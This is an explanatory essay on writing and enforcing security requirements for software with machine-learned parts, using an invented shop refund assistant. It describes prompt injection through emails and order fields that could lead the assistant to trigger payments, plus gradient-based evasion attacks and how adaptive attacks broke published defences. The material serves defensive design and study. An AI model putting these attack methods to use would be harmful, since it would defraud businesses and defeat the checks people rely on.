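# Security requirements for systems with machine-learned components, and why the model alone often cannot guarantee them

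## What a security requirement is and what a learned component changes

A security requirement, also called a security policy, is a statement of what must stay true of a system even when someone tries to make it false. For example, a bank requires that only the holder of an account can move money out of it. Engineers have written requirements like this for decades, and they enforce many of them with well-understood mechanisms such as passwords and encryption.

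A growing share of software contains machine-learned models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. The requirements on such software are the same as before, but they are harder to meet because nobody can state in full what a learned model should do. In the chapter *Security and Privacy* of his textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Christian Kästner (2025) concludes from this that many security properties "cannot be ensured just at the model level", and that some may be unrealistic altogether. His conclusion holds more fully for some requirements than for others.

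### Attackers, defences and trust boundaries

An attacker is anyone who tries to make a security requirement false. A defence mechanism is a part of the system that keeps the requirement true despite such attempts, such as a login check or a list of permissions. A vulnerability is a gap in the defence, and the defender must close every gap because an attacker needs to find only one. Some vulnerabilities are programming errors, but Kästner writes that the design was often inadequate from the start. His examples include sending data unencrypted over a public network, leaving a default administrator password in place, and relying on a machine-learned model for a critical security task.

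A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. Without one, a security requirement is hard to test, because an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat almost any system. Kästner contrasts juveniles who try to get a banned image past a content filter for bragging rights with state hackers, who have patience and resources. The state hackers are harder to stop, but a designer may reasonably worry more about the juveniles if they are much more likely to attack.

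An attacker's knowledge of a learned model matters a great deal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and look at the answers. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the strongest attacker it could face.

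A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram that data cross when they pass from people or components the designers do not trust to components on which a requirement depends. A public web form sits on such a line, and so does a database field that customers fill in. Software receives only the data that cross the boundary. An account name and password do not prove who entered them, so a requirement about people always depends partly on facts outside the machine, such as whether somebody wrote the password down.

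### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most security requirements fall into one of three classes. *Security and Privacy*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's course Machine Learning in Production, illustrates them with a college admission system that needs no machine learning.

Confidentiality means that only those authorised can learn information, directly or by inference. In the admission system, only staff and faculty of the department may view the applications. Integrity means that only those authorised can create or change data, or cause an action. Only the programme director can send out acceptance notices. Availability means that the service stays usable, in time and in quality, for those entitled to it. The application site must therefore handle the rush of applications on deadline day.

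United States law names the same three goals. OpenJurist's *Section 3542 · Definitions* defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction" and availability as "timely and reliable access". It describes confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", a phrase that recurs with small variations in more than twenty government publications listed in NIST's glossary entry for *confidentiality*. The law leaves open what counts as "authorized", "improper" or "timely", so someone has to specify this for each system before there is anything definite to enforce.

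A learned component adds new things to protect and new ways to attack them. The training data, the model itself and the prompts that developers write for it may all be secret, and an attacker may work out parts of them from the model's answers. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that such attacks breach confidentiality even while the system functions normally. (Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to class these as privacy attacks, as Vassilev and colleagues explain.) Integrity can also be breached indirectly. A user with no permission to change a content filter may still shift its behaviour by reporting harmless images as violent, if the developers train the next version on such reports. Availability has to cover quality as well as speed, since a filter that flags images at random is useless even while it runs.

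### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. To build an image classifier, for example, developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The trained model then assigns a label to any image, including images unlike any in the collection. A language model is fitted in a similar way to a very large body of text, and it produces text in response to text. Developers steer it with written instructions, called a prompt, that go into the same input as the material the model works on.

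A language model can also call tools if a program runs it in a loop. The program searches the model's output for requests, such as a database query, carries them out, and puts the results into the next prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call such a program an agent. Somebody may still catch a classifier's wrong label, but an agent may already have deleted a file or paid a bill by the time anyone looks at its mistake.

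In the chapter *Introduction*, Kästner compares the documentation of two functions. The first function computes tax deductions. Its documentation refers to the relevant part of the tax code, so one programmer can implement the function and another can rely on it without looking inside. The second function transcribes speech, and its documentation contains only "Return the text spoken within the audio file" and a row of question marks. Nobody can write down the right output for every recording, with its noise and dialects, and developers use machine learning precisely for tasks they cannot specify. They then ask whether the component works well enough, on average, on test data, instead of whether it is correct.

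Kästner grants that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software too, but some security rules can be fully specified even in a program whose other parts are not. For example, the rule that one account may not open another account's files takes a single line to specify, and a programmer can isolate the code for that rule and test it. A learned model generally has no such separable part, because whatever keeps it from revealing a secret lies in the same parameters that produce the rest of its behavior.

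For this reason Kästner, in *Planning for Mistakes*, recommends that designers treat a model as an unreliable component that may fail at unknown times for unknown reasons. The usual reliability calculations are of limited help here. An engineer can estimate how often a steel axle breaks, and because axles break largely independently of each other, a spare makes the train safer by a calculable amount. A model's mistakes cluster, so the obstacle detector of a driverless train might be right 99.99 percent of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users. A second detector would be a poor spare, since models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

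### Average error and error under attack

Developers usually measure a classifier on test data, a sample of ordinary inputs that they kept out of the training. Write $f$ for the model and $D$ for the distribution of ordinary inputs $x$ with their right answers $y$. The average error is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

An attacker does not draw his inputs from $D$. Let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that he can submit in place of $x$ without changing the right answer, for instance the same photograph with some pixels altered; $x$ itself belongs to the set. The error under attack is

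$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')\neq y \ \text{ for some } x'\in A(x)\big].$$

This second quantity is at least as large as the average error, and it can be large even when the average error is small. A classifier that is right on 99 percent of ordinary inputs may be wrong on every input an attacker submits, because the attacker searches for inputs in the remaining 1 percent and submits only those.

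An attacker who knows nothing about the model can find mistakes by sending ordinary inputs drawn at random and observing the results. If the model errs on 1 percent of such inputs, the probability of finding at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63 percent, after 100 tries and exceeds 99 percent after 500. Most trained classifiers return the same output for the same input, so the attacker can keep using any mistake he finds. If he knows the model's parameters, he can search far more effectively by calculating which small changes to an input push the model towards an error.

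*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured how large the difference can be, using a white-box attack on a classifier that had received only normal training. For each input, the attack took 20 calculated steps from each of three random starting points, with a limit on how far any single value in the input could move, and the worst outcome counted. The classifier got 0 of 10,000 inputs right. Training a model on attacked inputs helps considerably but leaves a large gap. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to compare models built to resist attack. The models label 82 to 94 percent of ordinary images correctly and 27 to 64 percent of attacked ones.

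Some researchers have doubted that we can learn much about security from such figures. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the contest over tiny pixel changes a "toy game", useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no real-world case in which an attacker had to keep his changes imperceptible, and warns that a defence which raises the error rate on ordinary inputs should be presumed to make a system less secure until someone shows otherwise. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to other systems, but they should not reassure a defender much. Real attackers often lack the model's parameters, which makes their work harder, but they can send inputs that resemble no existing example. A fraudster who writes to a shop can write anything he likes, so the shop cannot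 infer from its model's accuracy on ordinary inputs how the model will handle his messages.

### The claim about the model level

Without a complete specification, nobody can show that a model gives the right output for every input. In practice, every model gives some wrong outputs, and attackers look for them. The model alone therefore cannot guarantee a requirement that holds only if the model is always right, as Kästner concludes.

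The argument applies to many security requirements, but not all. If developers remove card numbers from the training data, no attacker can get the model to reveal card numbers memorised from that data. Some training algorithms also provide narrow mathematical guarantees of privacy. Beyond such cases, Kästner thinks broad guarantees at the model level are unlikely ever to come. Vassilev and colleagues independently support this view. They know of no information-theoretic security proof (one that holds whatever the attacker's computing power) for widely used learning algorithms, and they describe most defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work.

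The claim also allows that the whole system, through its other components, may ensure what the model alone cannot. Driverless trains usually run on fenced tracks, and platform doors that open only when a train is in the station keep passengers off the rails, whatever the vision model outputs. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the same distinction to security tests, treating an input that causes a model to make an error as a real concern but not as proof that anyone has broken into the larger system. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to restrict a model's effect with components that don't use machine learning, but adds that this may limit the benefit of having the model.

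Even then, some requirements cannot be guaranteed. A platform may want its filter to catch every violent image, but ordinary code cannot check whether the filter has succeeded. Kästner observes that wrong predictions are usually hard to detect directly, since otherwise the prediction might not be needed. A limit on how many images an account may post is easy to enforce outside the model, because ordinary code can count the images. Whether a requirement can be guaranteed therefore depends largely on whether someone can express it in terms that ordinary code can check.

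### An example: the refund assistant

An invented system will serve as the example from here on. An online shop has built an assistant to handle the thousands of emails it receives each day about late parcels and broken goods. The assistant uses a language model that the shop's developers trained further on two years of old correspondence. When an email arrives, a program places it in the model's input below the developers' instructions. The model typically responds by requesting an order record, which the program fetches and adds to the input. The model then drafts a reply, which a member of staff reads and sends. If the model's output also contains a refund request, with an order number and an amount, the program passes it straight to a payment service. This design has no defences yet, so the service pays whatever the assistant's account requests.

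| Part of the system | What it holds or does | Who can write to it or set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Order records | Names, addresses, purchases, prices, delivery notes | Staff and the checkout software; customers, through the name and delivery-note fields |
| Instructions | The shop's refund rules and the tone of its replies | The developers |
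| Training correspondence | Two years of emails and the replies to them | Customers and staff, at the time of writing |
| Order lookup | Returns any order record on request | The assistant |
| Drafts folder | Replies awaiting dispatch | The assistant and staff |
| Payment service | Refunds money to a customer's card | The assistant and the finance department |

Each row of permissions looks sensible on its own, and no customer has access to the payment service. But a customer can write an email that becomes part of the model's input, and the model's output can trigger a payment, so anyone with an email account has a path to the shop's money. The path crosses a trust boundary at the inbox. Past that point, the instructions, the email and the order record form a single stretch of text, and nothing in the model reliably separates the shop's words from the sender's. An attacker can exploit this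 with prompt injection, text in the email that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The last place to stop the attack is between the model's output and the payment service, where the shop could install a reference monitor, a component that checks every refund request against fixed rules.

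## How to write the requirements

A reference monitor can enforce only rules that someone has written, and the shop has not yet written any security requirements for its refund assistant. Many projects neglect this step. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2021 literature review in which failure to negotiate security requirements properly came up with a frequency of 46 percent, and failure to validate them with 40 percent. Machine learning requirements are especially easy to overlook. Most people would think to forbid users from deleting each other's posts, but fewer would think to forbid anyone from reconstructing the training images from the model.

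### A grid of assets

An asset is something an attacker might want to read, change or disable. Kästner's chapter *Security and Privacy* names several that come with machine learning: the training data, the model and its prompts, the inference data (the inputs the model receives once it is in use) and the telemetry (records of how people use the system). A designer can pair each of these four assets with confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ask what must stay true for each of the twelve pairs.

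Kästner illustrates every cell of the table with the example of an image-sharing site that filters out depictions of violence. A classifier examines the images, and a language model examines any text inside them. The site first trained the classifier on a public dataset and images its staff had labelled. It retrains the classifier regularly, adding images that several users have reported, which it labels as violent, and popular images that nobody has reported, which it labels as harmless.

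| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Users cannot recover the forbidden images from which the classifier learned | Only the moderation team can edit labels by hand | Tampered images in the public dataset cannot make the filter useless |
| Model and prompts | Users cannot learn the exact prompt, or where the classifier draws the line | Only the developers responsible can replace the model or edit the prompt | The classifier keeps up when somebody uploads images in bulk |
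| Inference data | Only people whom a user has selected can see that user's private posts | Nobody can post in another user's name | Very large images from one account cannot hold up everyone else's uploads |
| Telemetry | Outsiders cannot find out whether users flagged a given image | False reports cannot teach the next model to treat animal-welfare messages as violent | False reports cannot make the next model flag images at random |

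Ordinary permissions are enough for some of these cells. The site can restrict who edits labels or replaces the model, just as it restricts access to any other file. In other cells, an attacker has indirect access, which means he can reach the asset using only the permissions every user has.

A user may be able to infer training data from a model's outputs. Models tend to be more confident about inputs close to their training data, so a user who sees confidence scores can submit a picture and judge whether the classifier was trained on it. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that training builds some aspects of confidential data into the model itself. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model therefore also obtains traces of that data, regardless of the permissions on the database.

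False reports also give an attacker indirect access to the model, and the attacker can use them to target a single image. Someone who wants another user's photograph taken down can upload similar photographs, report them from a second account and wait for the site to retrain the model. So for each cell, a designer has to ask who has permission and who could get the same result without it.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

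The entries in the grid describe people, posts and accounts, but a programmer needs to know what a component should output for each input. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, researchers in requirements engineering (the study of how to establish and record what a system should do), worked out how to get from the first kind of statement to the second. Zave dates the mature form of their scheme to a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering".

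A requirement $R$ states what should be true in the world once the system is running. A specification $S$ states how a component should behave at its inputs and outputs. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that it should give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the world. Domain assumptions $D$ (the letter has no connection with a distribution of inputs) describe how the world behaves by itself, including how events in the world show up in the machine's inputs. Together they should satisfy

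$$D, S \models R,$$

which means that $R$ holds in every situation in which $D$ and $S$ both hold. The finished program must in turn satisfy $S$. Zave and Nelson, in *Validation of Formal Models*, also require $D$ and $S$ to be consistent with each other, because otherwise the system cannot work as specified. There is a logical reason to check this as well. Contradictory statements imply everything, so a derivation from them would "prove" $R$ without making it true.

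Suppose the shop requires that a refund reach only the person who paid for the order. The specification could be that the payment service sends money only to the card recorded for that order. To derive the requirement from this specification, we must also assume that the recorded card belongs to the person who paid. If the checkout software sometimes records the wrong card, some refunds will go to the wrong people even though the payment service meets its specification.

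Kästner's chapter *Gathering Requirements* illustrates a false assumption with the fatal 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing and must never engage in the air. The software could not directly observe whether the plane was in the air, so its designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, neither was true for several seconds after touchdown. The software therefore blocked the reversers after the plane had landed, exactly as its specification required.

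In Warsaw the weather broke the assumption by chance, but an attacker looks for assumptions to break. For example, a shop that ranks its products by their reviews assumes that honest customers wrote them, and a seller can make that assumption false by writing fake reviews. Kästner considers wrong assumptions a much more pressing problem than programming errors in almost all discussions of safety and security, although engineers focus mostly on the errors.

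With a learned component, $S$ is a problem too. Suppose the shop relied on its language model alone to decide refunds. The specification would have to define, for every possible email, whether the model should request a refund, and nobody can write that down. The developers have only a test score, say 98 percent correct decisions on 2,000 old emails.

They could try to turn the score into a specification that the model decides correctly about 98 percent of the time on emails drawn from the same distribution as the test emails. To conclude anything about future refunds, they would have to add to $D$ the assumption that future emails come from that distribution. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies Zave and Jackson's scheme to learned systems, points out that learned behaviour depends implicitly on such assumptions. An attacker can falsify this one with a single email unlike the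 old ones. Even if it held, they could only draw a conclusion about the share of correct decisions, which would not rule out any particular refund.

### Attempts to specify a learned component

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) compared the characteristics of learned models with an established standard for software quality, and found that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness had the greatest effect on the standard's quality models. The position paper *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proposed extracting a widely accepted benchmark for a hard-to-define concept, such as "pedestrian", and comparing the training data and the model against it. If the benchmark includes people in wheelchairs and the training data contain none, the comparison shows the gap before the model goes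 into use. This helps with omissions that somebody can think of, but it does not determine what the model will do with an image designed to fool it.

Others treat the data themselves as the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that a dataset must count as part of the system's specification and must therefore meet the same standards of correctness and completeness. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) takes a similar view and says the specification should cover the model's expected response to adversarial attacks. These proposals encourage developers to examine their data as carefully as they would a written document. But a dataset specifies the right output only for the examples it contains. Outsiders may also have written some of the data, as customers wrote half of the shop's.

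*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports the requirements researcher Daniel Berry's view that a model's specification consists of the measures used to evaluate it, the values that count as acceptable, and the information about the context that justifies those values. A customer and a supplier can agree on such a document and test against it. For security, however, the context has to include an attacker, and testers can measure only the attacks they try. A model with acceptable results against twenty known attacks may still fail against a new one.

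None of these proposals has closed the gap. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected 163 papers for a review and classed only nine under eliciting and specifying requirements. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) still describes specifying training data as an open challenge. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

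Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that the situation is less new than it looks, because engineers already cope with weak specifications, wrong specifications and components that interact in unforeseen ways. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, agrees that complete specifications are often impractical but considers language models different in kind. She argues that their statistical foundation cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs, and that claims about their results can only be probabilistic.

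Shaw's argument applies fully to test scores, but security requirements can still use probabilities, as cryptography does. If a program picks a 128-bit key at random, an attacker's guess is right with probability $2^{-128}$ whichever key he guesses, because the defender made the random choice. A probability can support a security requirement if it holds for everything the attacker can do, and a score of 98 percent on old emails does not meet that condition.

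Shaw proposes replacing specifications with credentials. A credential is a set of entries, each of which records an attribute, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. In her example, one entry records the requirement that a system respond within 10 milliseconds 90 percent of the time. Another records a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, and a third records an observed 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility. The shop could similarly record that 3 percent of test attacks on its model succeeded, with low credibility because the testers used only published attacks. A credential doesn't guarantee anything, but it keeps readers from mistaking a measurement for a guarantee.

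### Access and information flow

An access requirement limits who may make a request, as in the rule that only the assistant and the finance department may call the payment service. A program can decide each request by checking who made it. An information-flow requirement limits what a piece of information may influence after somebody has read it with permission. Suppose the shop's assistant may read any order record and draft a reply to any customer. It can copy Bob's address into a reply to Alice without breaking either of these access rules, so forbidding that takes an information-flow requirement.

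The Purdue University lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducability* make a related criticism of the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of access rules for computers that hold military secrets. The model describes mechanisms that prevent illegal information flows, but it does not define what the absence of an illegal flow means. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied a definition, called noninterference.

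Let $w$ be a sequence of inputs to a system, each from some user, and let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after that sequence. For a group of users $G$, let $\mathrm{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence with the group's inputs removed. The group does not interfere with $u$ if

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w)=\mathrm{out}_u\big(\mathrm{purge}_G(w)\big)\quad\text{for every sequence } w.$$

In other words, $u$ sees exactly what he would have seen if the group had never used the system. The same idea applies to stored data. Write $h$ for Bob's order record, $l$ for everything else that goes into the system, including Alice's email, and $F(h,l)$ for the reply to Alice. Bob's record does not interfere with her reply if

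$$F(h,l)=F(h',l)\quad\text{for all } h,\ h' \text{ and } l.$$

Nobody can tell from one reply whether this condition holds. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to open with "Good morning" if Bob has ordered medicine and with "Hello" if he has not. The reply opens with "Hello" and says when her parcel will arrive. It contains no word from Bob's record, and a reply that leaks nothing could look the same. Detecting the leak requires a second run with the same email but a different record for Bob, in which the reply opens with "Good morning". Conversely, a reply that contains Bob's address may leak nothing, because Alice may have typed the address into her own email.

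Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider describe this difference in general terms in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs is in that set. "No refund above 50 euros without approval" is an ordinary property, because a single run with a forbidden refund violates it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the system's whole set of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. Comparing two runs can show that a system violates it, but a monitor that watches one run at a time generally cannot decide whether it holds.

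A language model's output is usually partly random, so two replies may differ even when Bob's record hasn't changed. $F(h,l)$ then has to stand for the probability distribution of the reply, and a tester must compare many runs with one record against many runs with the other.

Strict noninterference also forbids things that the shop wants. If Bob buys the last lamp, Alice will learn from the shop's reply that lamps are out of stock, so his order has influenced what she sees. The shop can list such exceptions, but training is a harder problem. If no customer's old emails could affect the replies that other customers receive, the model could have learned nothing useful from those emails. For training data, the shop can at most require a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the model, such as differential privacy provides.

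### Three requirements for the refund assistant

The shop's managers might begin with "the model must not be tricked". Nobody can build or test a system from that, and each reader may understand "tricked" differently. Shaw retells an older example of such a misunderstanding from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The engineers of a chemical reactor asked for the computer to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. They meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant settings in the software, such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that admits catalyst. The program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

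A usable requirement names the asset and the event that must not happen to it. It also states the attacker's powers and sets a bound that separates success from failure. Finally, it names the component responsible and the evidence that would show whether it holds. With these parts in mind, the shop replaces its sentence with three requirements:

- C1: No customer's record reaches another customer.
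- I1: No refund above 50 euros goes out without staff approval, and none goes to anyone but the original payer.
- A1: The shop answers 95 percent of emails within ten minutes, even when one sender floods the service.

| Part | C1 | I1 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Order records, and old emails in the training data | The shop's money | The answering service |
| Forbidden event | A customer learns something from another customer's record, directly or by inference | The shop pays too much without approval, or pays the wrong person | Other customers wait too long because of the flood |
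| Attacker's powers | Sends any emails, fills in the name and delivery note on his own orders, knows the design; has no staff account | The same | Sends any number of emails, of any length, from one address |
| Bound | No influence from order records, apart from listed exceptions such as stock levels; a stated limit for old emails | 50 euros for all refunds on one order together; nothing to anyone else | 95 percent within ten minutes in any hour, leaving out the flooder's own emails |
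| Responsible component | Order lookup and the training procedure | A check in front of the payment service | The program that accepts and queues emails |
| Evidence | Paired runs with one record changed; review of the lookup code; analysis of the training procedure | Review of the check, and tests with forbidden requests | Load tests with a simulated flood |

The bounds need to be defined more carefully than in the short versions. If I1 applied to each refund separately, an attacker could collect 200 euros in four payments of 50, so the shop has to add up all refunds on the same order. A1 would have a similar weakness if it counted a flooder's emails. Suppose a flooder sends 10,000 emails in an hour and gets an answer to each within ten minutes, while all 400 other customers wait longer. The shop would then satisfy A1, because it answered about 96 percent of the 10,400 emails in time.

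I1 contains no condition about whether somebody has tricked the model. Ordinary code can compare the amount with 50 euros, compare the card with the one used for payment, and look for an approval, so I1 can hold even if the model requests refunds at random. However, I1 is weaker than the managers wanted. A customer who persuades the model that an undamaged vase arrived broken can still collect up to 50 euros on that order and try again with the next. Settling for I1 follows Kästner's advice in *Gathering Requirements* to choose a weaker, more realistic requirement when the assumptions behind an ambitious one do not hold.

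A1 also depends on people, because staff read each draft before sending it. The shop could specify that the software drafts a reply to 95 percent of emails within eight minutes, and assume that staff send each draft within two minutes. Together, these imply A1. But if 5,000 emails arrive at once, they produce 5,000 drafts, and the assumption about staff fails even though the software still meets its specification. The program that queues emails must therefore also limit how many drafts replying to one sender reach the staff at once.

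### Searching for missing requirements

Three requirements are unlikely to cover everything that can go wrong. Threat modelling is a systematic way to find the rest. Analysts draw a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for components and stores of data, arrows show what passes between them, and lines mark the trust boundaries. They then examine every box and arrow with a checklist, commonly Microsoft's STRIDE, which is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *Security and Privacy* applies STRIDE to the arrow along which users upload images, and analysts can examine the arrow from customers to the shop's inbox in a similar way.

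| Threat | Uploading an image | Emailing the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing identity | Upload under another user's name | Write from a forged address |
| Tampering with data | Alter an image on its way to the site | Alter a customer's email on its way to the shop |
| Repudiation | Deny having uploaded an image after the site blocks the account | Deny having asked for a refund |
| Information disclosure | See the filter's precise confidence scores | Receive details of a stranger's order |
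| Denial of service | Overload the site with very large images | Send thousands of long emails |
| Elevation of privilege | Run hidden code through a bug in the program that opens image files | Cause a payment, which no customer has permission to do |

The first row shows a gap in C1. The requirement is about customers, but the software identifies them only by email address, and an attacker can write to the shop under Bob's address and ask what Bob ordered. If the attacker sets his own address as the separate address for replies, an ordinary mail program will send Bob's details to him. The shop must therefore also require that replies about an order go only to the address stored with that order. This still assumes that nobody else can read Bob's mail.

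Checking the arrow from staff to the payment service for repudiation reveals another omission. Someone who approved a fraudulent refund of 400 euros could later deny it, so the shop must keep a record of approvals that staff cannot alter. If staff rely on the model's summary when approving refunds, an email that manipulates the model can also manipulate the summary, and a refund of 400 euros may appear on the screen as 40. The screen must therefore take the amount and the payee from the refund request itself.

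Attacks can also arrive through the delivery-note field, which customers can write to. Its text passes from the order records into the model's input whenever the assistant handles that order, so a shop that screened only its emails for hidden instructions would miss this route. Another arrow runs from the old correspondence to the training procedure, which means an email sent today may be part of the next training set. None of the three requirements protects the training data from changes, although I1 limits what a badly trained model can cost.

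The diagram has to include the parts that exist only while developers build the model. McGraw and colleagues divide a generic learning system into nine components, including dataset assembly and evaluation of the trained model, and list 78 risks. Their list usefully supplements STRIDE, whose categories predate this kind of learned component and give little help with, for instance, a model that performs well in tests only because it has memorised its training data. Because no team can act on every entry, analysts usually rate each threat's likelihood and damage on a rough scale, multiply the two, and deal with the highest scores first.

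A threat model can also go out of date even if no existing component's code changes. If the shop lets its assistant read a courier's tracking page, text that the courier controls enters the model's input, and the analysts have a new data flow to examine.

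## Integrity of decisions when inputs or training data are manipulated

Requirement I1 limits what a wrong refund can cost the shop, but it doesn't make the assistant's decisions any more accurate. An attacker can cause wrong decisions by crafting inputs to a trained model (evasion) or by influencing its training data (poisoning). Researchers have proved guarantees for the model itself against both attacks. These guarantees are exact, but much narrower than the requirement a shop would want.

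Suppose the shop now asks for a photograph with every complaint about broken goods. An image classifier labels each photograph "damaged" or "undamaged", and the assistant requests a refund only if the label is "damaged". A customer whose vase arrived intact therefore has an incentive to submit a photograph that the classifier will wrongly label "damaged".

### How evasion works

Write $x$ for his photograph, as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and $o$ for the label he wants. Evasion is a search for a change $d$ such that

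$$f(x+d)=o,$$

usually with the condition that $d$ is small. As *Security and Privacy* explains, any input with the desired output will do in the simplest case. The condition matters if a person may look at the photograph as well.

If the customer knows the model's parameters, he can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the photograph raises the score for "damaged" fastest. He takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. If he can only send queries but receives confidence scores, he can try random changes and keep those that raise the score. A shop that returns no scores and limits the number of tries makes the search harder, though still possible.

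Such changes exist because the classifier's learned boundary between images of damaged and undamaged goods differs in places from the one the shop intends. Training fits the boundary only to a finite set of examples. Any image that lies between the learned and intended boundaries gets the wrong label.

The number of values in an image helps an attacker push it across a classifier's decision boundary, because small changes to many values add up. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values, as many as a small colour image has, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing one value by 0.03 typically moves the score by only 0.0003. Changing every value by 0.03, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 0.92, although the image looks almost the same.

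Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly used cruder methods. Spammers have long used trial and error, misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones. Kästner notes that nearly all sophisticated attacks on particular models, such as stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign, come from academics who wanted to show that such attacks were feasible.

### Adversarial training and the defences that failed

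The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+d,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

In practice, a program attacks the current model on each training image, with changes no larger than $\varepsilon$, and then adjusts the parameters so that the attacked image gets the right label. The attack only approximates the maximum inside the brackets, so a model that learns to withstand it may still fail against a better attack.

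Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers claimed, without proof, that they were robust to white-box attacks. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place. Some defences first cleaned the image in a step through which nobody could calculate a gradient. Since a cleaned image closely resembles the original, the researchers ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

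Adaptive attacks defeated six of seven defenses completely and one partially, within the limits that the defenders had set for an attacker. The original tests of these defenses had been misleading because they did not include adaptive attacks. An adversarially trained model kept an accuracy of 47 percent on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks that could change no value in the image by more than 0.031.

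### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* takes its figures from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. With the same limit of about 0.031 per value, the best model on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent. (A figure caption in the same paper gives the highest result as 64 percent, but the text names the model and gives the higher number.) The same model labels 93.6 percent of ordinary images correctly, 5.9 percentage points fewer than the best undefended classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the best model reaches 62.12 percent under attack with half that limit, and 78.8 percent on ordinary images. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be stronger ones outside it.

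The progress since 2018 is real, but even these figures are probably too high. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Their combinations of attacks from a large pool did at least as well as RobustBench's standard test against most of 13 defences. Rankings also depend on how large a change the attacker is permitted to make. When Scionis and colleagues varied this limit under one distance measure, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places. A buyer who compares two models at a single limit may therefore choose the one that is less robust to slightly larger changes.

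It is also unclear whether 100 percent robust accuracy is the right target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team labelled 2,629 images that their best model had misclassified under attack. Their accuracy was on average 25 percent lower on the attacked images than on the originals. They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because the attack had apparently changed what the image showed, so the model's answer was not clearly a mistake. The study projects a ceiling for robust accuracy of about 90 percent. Three team members are a small sample, but their results suggest that a limit on pixel changes only roughly separates changes that preserve the correct answer from those that alter it.

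### Randomized smoothing

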